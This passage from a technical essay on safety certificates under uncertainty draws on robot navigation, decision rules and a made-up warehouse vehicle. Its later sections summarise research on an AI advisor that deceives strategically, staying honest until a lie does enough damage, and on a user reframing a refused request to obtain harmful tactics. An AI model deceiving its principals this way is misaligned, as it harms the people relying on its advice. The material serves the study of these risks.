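| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right estimate and far better than one with a badly wrong estimate. In mostly safe worlds, however, its caution led to high regret. Each choice of the worse option there adds 0.4 points of regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse option 99 times.

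This experiment does not test what happens when an agent's hypotheses leave out the truth altogether. Even the badly wrong Bayesian agent gave risky worlds a prior weight of 1 percent, and the designers had included such worlds in the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses. If both options had carried a danger that neither description included, the infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case calculation would have ignored it too. Infra-Bayesianism requires only that one of its sets contain the truth, which is weaker than requiring the exact truth to have nonzero prior weight. A set that includes every possible partner would always meet this requirement, but the agent would then be guaranteed only the worst-case minimum.

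## Choosing between conservative and informative bounds, and writing the certificate

A bound that allows for every possible partner is hard to break, but it may be too high to guide decisions. Each added assumption can lower the bound but may be false. The operator has to decide which assumptions to accept and state them where readers of the certificate will see them.

### The law of decreasing credibility

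Suppose again that 2 percent of the warehouse vehicle's encounters are with people outside the class. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it.

| Added assumption | Bound on the risk per encounter |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The certificate is right about modelled workers, and the outside share is 2% | 0.021 |
| A separate sensor prevents contact in at least nine out of ten encounters with outsiders | 0.003 |
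| Outsiders are no more dangerous than modelled workers | 0.001 |

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses the term *law of decreasing credibility* for the general pattern that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. This is partly a matter of logic, because adding an assumption to a list cannot make the whole list more probable. The law does not determine how much each assumption reduces credibility. Engineers can test the sensor, so assuming that it works may reduce credibility only slightly. Assuming that cyclists are as safe as trained workers reduces it far more.

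Researchers can always reach certainty by making strong enough assumptions, as Manski notes in an earlier paper. He calls the result *incredible certitude* when the assumptions have little support. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) concludes that it has some appeal in a few contexts at most and should not be general practice. In one form, "dueling certitudes", experts with different assumptions publish contradictory exact predictions. Two certifiers could likewise report risks of 0.0004 and 0.02 for the same vehicle because they modelled different workers.

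Researchers may also replace a relevant question with one they can answer exactly. Manski accuses some economists of doing this by estimating a treatment's effect only in the subgroup for which the data give a single figure. A certifier who reports 0.001 for modelled workers does the same if the operator wanted to know the risk for everyone in the building.

Critics of cautious bounds usually complain that they are too wide. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers with a wide range should accept that they cannot draw the strong conclusion they wanted. The warehouse figures support both views. With a bound of 0.021 and a tolerated risk of 0.01, the operator can conclude that the evidence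 does not yet justify running the vehicle. But a bound of 1 would be the same for any vehicle, so it cannot help anyone choose between two of them.

### The freezing robot problem

Worst-case planning can also stop an agent from acting at all. In 2010 Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) explains that once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a safe path usually exists.

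The problem arises easily if the planner assumes only a limit on walking speed. At 1.6 metres per second, a person can be anywhere within 3.2 metres after two seconds, so two people standing 6 metres apart could close the gap between them. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that worst-case planning needs no accurate prediction as long as the limits hold, but is known to cause freezing in dense crowds. It also reports that planning from predictions is more efficient, but that the safety constraints can become invalid when people don't behave as predicted.

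Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path in advance, so better predictions of each person do not solve the problem. For example, people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot looks for a way around them, although they would have made room for it. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots in crowds, gives the same explanation.

Trautman tested robots in a university dining hall at peak hours, in 488 runs. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reports that a planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs, while a planner that expected people and robot to make room for each other was unsafe in 19 percent of 108 runs. Part of this difference arose because a smaller share of the cooperative planner's runs took place in dense crowds. Its rates at each density imply that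 about 32 percent of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the other planner's mix of crowds, which is still about half the other planner's rate. In the densest crowds, above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed.

These results weaken the case for caution, because the planner that ignored cooperation was both less safe and less useful. Trautman warns that highly evasive paths can be dangerous and describes a run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. Similarly, a warehouse vehicle that stops whenever it is unsure could block an emergency exit.

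However, the cooperative planner also assumes that partners will make room, and someone reading a phone may not. Trautman and Patel reject the extreme version, in which everybody gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous.

Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, measured the drawbacks of caution in a simulated corridor. A cautious planner predicted where pedestrians would walk and put a high penalty on entering the space in front of them. A simpler planner treated pedestrians as stationary. Each planner had 100 runs per crowd size, with 20 seconds per run to reach its goal.

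| Pedestrians | Cautious planner reached goal | Cautious planner ran out of time | Simple planner reached goal | Simple planner collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 7% | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 78% | 22% | 29% | 71% |
| 7 | 41% | 59% | 18% | 82% |

The cautious planner never collided and reached its goal more often than the simple one, but it ran out of time in most runs with seven pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians moved along straight lines or circles, exactly as the planner predicted, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform with pedestrians outside this class. Mundane also points out that the method has no formal safety guarantee, because the penalty discourages dangerous paths without forbidding them.

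### Which human actions to allow for

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, make the degree of caution an explicit choice. The designer specifies which actions a person might take, given what the AI system currently knows. This *allowable* set can include everything a person could do, or exclude reckless acts such as knowingly causing harm. The system then plays a game against an imaginary adversary who may use only allowable actions:

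V = max_π min_β min_t ℓ(t).

Here π is the system's policy, β is the person's policy and ℓ(t) is the safety margin at time t, which is negative in a failure. If V is at least zero, the system has a policy that avoids failure whatever allowable actions the person takes.

The allowable set can determine whether the agent can do its job. Suppose the warehouse vehicle takes half a second to stop and has 2 metres of clearance when it passes a worker. In that half second, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres, but someone sprinting at 6 metres per second covers 3. The vehicle can therefore pass if the set contains only walking, but has to wait until the aisle is empty if the set also contains sprinting.

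Bajcsy and Fisac favour caution, arguing that safety should be possible for any conceivable human behaviour. But they note that a system concerned only with safety would probably be too cautious to be useful, so they propose a *safety filter*, which lets the system do its normal task until an action would lead to a situation that a fallback policy could no longer keep safe. In one of their examples, a chatbot helps a child prepare food. If it suggests a bowl without saying what kind, the child may later put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter changes the advice to a microwave-safe bowl.

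Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the filter prevents failures for every task policy and all allowable human behaviour, provided that the system starts in a safe situation and the filter correctly predicts whether the fallback will work. The guarantee covers only failures that the system can recognise. A chatbot, for instance, may not detect that a remark has hurt someone. They expect that AI systems built with machine learning will have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare disasters would remain possible.

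### When an AI system cannot tell who is asking

A system that advises the public may not know whether a user is in the class for which its advice is safe. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to fear such treatment from a coworker, it listed typical tactics with examples, although someone planning to use the tactics could have asked the same question.

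Mattsson and colleagues model this as a game between a defender and an attacker with opposite interests. Neither can always work out the best strategy alone, but an AI system can. They prove that the following three statements cannot all be true:

- The system's advice always enables the defender to find the best defence.
- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to find the best attack.
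- The defender and the attacker receive the same advice.

In almost all such games, anyone who knows the best defence can find the best attack by solving a system of linear equations. The proof relies on this and assumes that the attacker can solve that system, as well as every problem the defender can solve.

The theorem shows that a system can't give complete help to defenders alone, but partial advice may still favour them. Another of the paper's games has four equally likely situations. The defender's move alone decides the result in two of them, and the attacker's move alone does in the other two. Without advice, each side gets half the points on average. If the system publicly reveals the situation only when the defender's move matters, the defender gets three quarters. If it always reveals the situation, the defender gets only half again. A designer who can't tell users apart should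 therefore look for advice that mainly defenders can use before deciding to refuse everyone.

The conflict disappears if the system can identify defenders and advise them privately. For instance, it could ask questions that only a real defender can answer. But Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker may imitate a defender for several rounds if the later advice is valuable enough.

### Relying on an AI system that may be an opponent

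Sometimes the AI system is the partner whose aims are unknown. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who must decide which patients to treat. A correct treatment earns 1 point, an unnecessary one loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated earns 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment but not which ones. An AI system can identify them from the patient attributes the designer reveals. It reports the truth if it is aligned with the designer, and tells the most damaging lie that fits the designer's data if it is opposed.

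Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment and the designer reveals only an attribute that singles out 10 percent of all patients. At best everyone in this group needs treatment, and at worst no one does, so the result is between 0.1 and −0.1 points per patient. The system cannot trick the designer into treating the other 90 percent, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which contradicts the known 30 percent. The designer can therefore limit the damage without knowing the system's aims.

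If 40 percent of patients need treatment, an opposed system has more room to lie. Suppose the attribute splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and everyone in the smaller group needs treatment. The system can claim that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. This claim matches the known average, so the designer treats the entire larger group, and every treatment is unnecessary.

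| Group singled out by the attribute | Best result | Worst result | Best choice if the probability of an opposed system is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

These thresholds are high because a mistake loses only as many points as a success gains. In the 30 percent example, if an unnecessary treatment lost 50 points, the designer should use the system only if the probability that it is opposed is below 1/51, or about 2 percent. It is hard to establish from past behaviour that the probability is this low, since an opposed system may give honest advice until a lie would do enough damage.

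### A fast vehicle or a slow one

The warehouse operator faces a similar choice. Suppose a fast vehicle is worth 1.0 per encounter, a contact subtracts 50 from that value, and a slow vehicle that never harms anyone is worth 0.4. If R is the fast vehicle's risk of contact per encounter, its average value is 1 − 50R, so the fast vehicle is better when R is below 0.6/50 = 0.012.

With δ = 0.001 for modelled workers and a risk of h with outsiders, the two vehicles are equally good at an outside share of

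s = (0.012 − 0.001) / (h − 0.001).

If every encounter with an outsider ends in contact, this is about 1.1 percent. If one in ten does, it is about 11 percent.

If the operator does not know h, the choice also depends on the decision rule. Manski describes three that are prominent in research on decisions under uncertainty. An operator using the *maximin* rule picks the vehicle with the higher worst-case value. One using the *minimax-regret* rule picks the vehicle with the smaller maximum shortfall from the better choice. One using the *expected-value* rule assigns probabilities to the possible risks and picks the vehicle with the higher average value.

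| Outside share | Lowest value of the fast vehicle | Largest regret of the fast vehicle | Expected value of the fast vehicle if h is 0.1 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2% | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 5% | −1.55 | 1.95 | 0.70 |
| 15% | −6.54 | 6.94 | 0.21 |

The slow vehicle is always worth 0.4, and its largest regret is 0.6, which occurs if the fast one would have harmed nobody. The operator switches to the slow vehicle at an outside share of 1.1 percent under maximin, 2.3 percent under minimax regret and 11 percent under expected value. The 11 percent threshold depends on the operator's belief that h averages 0.1. If tests had shown that h is never above 0.1, the maximin threshold would also be 11 percent. Spending money on such tests may therefore help the operator more than debating decision rules.

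Manski also considers mixtures of two options. At an outside share of 2 percent, using the fast vehicle in 57 percent of encounters lowers the largest regret to 0.26. But workers who meet the fast vehicle could still face a risk of 0.021, twice the tolerated limit. It would make more sense to send the fast vehicle into aisles that visitors cannot enter.

The tolerated risk is a separate limit, slightly stricter than the maximin comparison. At outside shares between 0.9 and 1.1 percent, the fast vehicle is worth more than the slow one even in the worst case, but its risk could exceed 0.01. A separate limit is reasonable because the operator benefits from faster deliveries, while the workers are the ones who could be hurt. In Manski's account, society chooses the values and researchers list the possible truths. Similarly, a certifier should report the range of possible risks and let the people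 responsible decide how heavily to weigh harm and which decision rule to use.

A simple pass mark can hide that choice. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov criticise doctors' use of statistical tests to choose treatments, because such tests fix the probability of an error however serious the error is. Suppose the operator approves the fast vehicle only after 299 encounters without contact, the test for a risk below 1 percent. If we multiply the probability of each wrong decision by the loss it causes, the expected loss from approving a vehicle that is too dangerous is at most about 0.0016 per later encounter. The expected loss from rejecting a good vehicle can be as high as 0.28. The test is far more cautious than a loss of 50 for harm would justify. An operator who wants that much caution should say so and give the reason.

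All three rules use only the possibilities on the operator's list. If the vehicle can knock over a rack and injure five people, the worst-case cost is higher than 50.

### A certificate for the warehouse vehicle

The next table continues the made-up example with a complete certificate for the fast vehicle. The employees' average risk may be up to Λ times the certified 0.001.

| Part of the certificate | Statement |
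|---|---|
| Harm and horizon | Contact between the vehicle and a person during one encounter of at most 100 steps |
| Partner class | Employees with a floor badge, on foot, at no more than 1.6 metres per second. Badge readers and speed sensors classify every encounter; unclear cases count as outside |
| Bound inside the class | Risk of at most 0.001 per encounter, on average, with nine experienced workers for every new one |
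| Bound as departures grow | Risk of at most (1 − s) × Λ × 0.001 + s × 0.1, where s is the outside share |
| Breakdown value | s = 7.2% if Λ is 3; Λ = 8.2 if s is 2% |
| Worst-case minimum | A mechanical limiter keeps the vehicle below 1.5 metres per second whatever anyone does. There is no bound on the risk of contact with someone who tries to cause it |
| Evidence on departures | Outside share of 2% in last month's log. No contact in 29 staged encounters with cyclists, runners and visitors. Half the staff are new in December, which makes Λ about 3 |
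| Withdrawal | The slow vehicle takes over if the outside share exceeds 5% in any week, if more than half the employees are new, after any change to the vehicle's software or the aisles, or after six months without new tests |

With s = 2 percent and Λ = 3, the bound is 0.0049, about half the tolerated risk. The figures 0.001 and 0.1 each come from samples at 95 percent confidence, so the combined bound is guaranteed with only 90 percent confidence. The certificate should also state this confidence level.

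The most important part of the certificate is a class whose membership observers can check without knowing whether harm occurred. If a certifier defined the class as "workers who behave responsibly", they could classify everyone who gets hit as irresponsible, and no accident could ever contradict the certificate. If badges and walking speeds define the class, an employee who walks at a normal speed and gets hit counts against the 0.001 bound.

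The figure of 0.1 for outsiders applies only to people who behave like those in the staged encounters. If outsiders might deliberately cause a contact, the operator has to replace 0.1 with 1. The breakdown value for s then falls from 7.2 to 0.7 percent, and the measured share of 2 percent is above the breakdown value. The certificate therefore also depends on the locks and guards that keep hostile people out of the building, and the operator should list them among the assumptions.

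Most of the withdrawal conditions concern the assumptions rather than accidents, because at a realistic level of risk, accidents are so rare that the assumptions could be wrong for years before anyone got hurt. The conditions also include what happens after withdrawal, since the certificate's expiry doesn't by itself stop the fast vehicle from running.

Most people will read only a summary of the certificate. For this vehicle it could be: "The risk of contact is at most 0.001 per encounter with employees walking on the floor. The overall risk stays below 0.01 as long as visitors, cyclists and runners make up less than 7 percent of encounters, even if half the staff are new. These limits do not cover anyone who tries to get hit." This is longer than "99.9 percent safe", but a site manager can learn from it what to watch.

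### How current rules describe the people they assume

Industrial standards already contain some of these parts. The ISO standard for protective devices on machinery defines its class by a fixed walking speed and a minimum age, so observers can test whether someone belongs to it. The separation formula also implies a breakdown value. If a machine stops in half a second and the designer allows exactly 800 millimetres for the approach, the distance is too short for anyone faster than the assumed speed. A distance of 1,000 millimetres would be enough for speeds of up to 2 metres per second, and a certificate could state this margin in one line.

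The IEEE standard on other road users, amended in 2025, also lists assumptions about their behaviour, but the designer still needs data to estimate the share of behaviour that falls outside those assumptions.

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many robot demonstrations in dense crowds report neither controlled crowd densities nor tests at densities beyond those used in development. Readers cannot tell which crowds the results cover or how quickly performance gets worse outside that range.

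For the most capable AI models, some developers define the class by identity. Mattsson and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that have initially limited access to frontier models to approved parties. An approved list is easy to check, but checking it does not establish how an approved user will behave or whether someone else is using the account. A certificate based on such a list would also need an estimate of how many requests come from stolen or misused accounts, and a limit on the harm one such request can cause.
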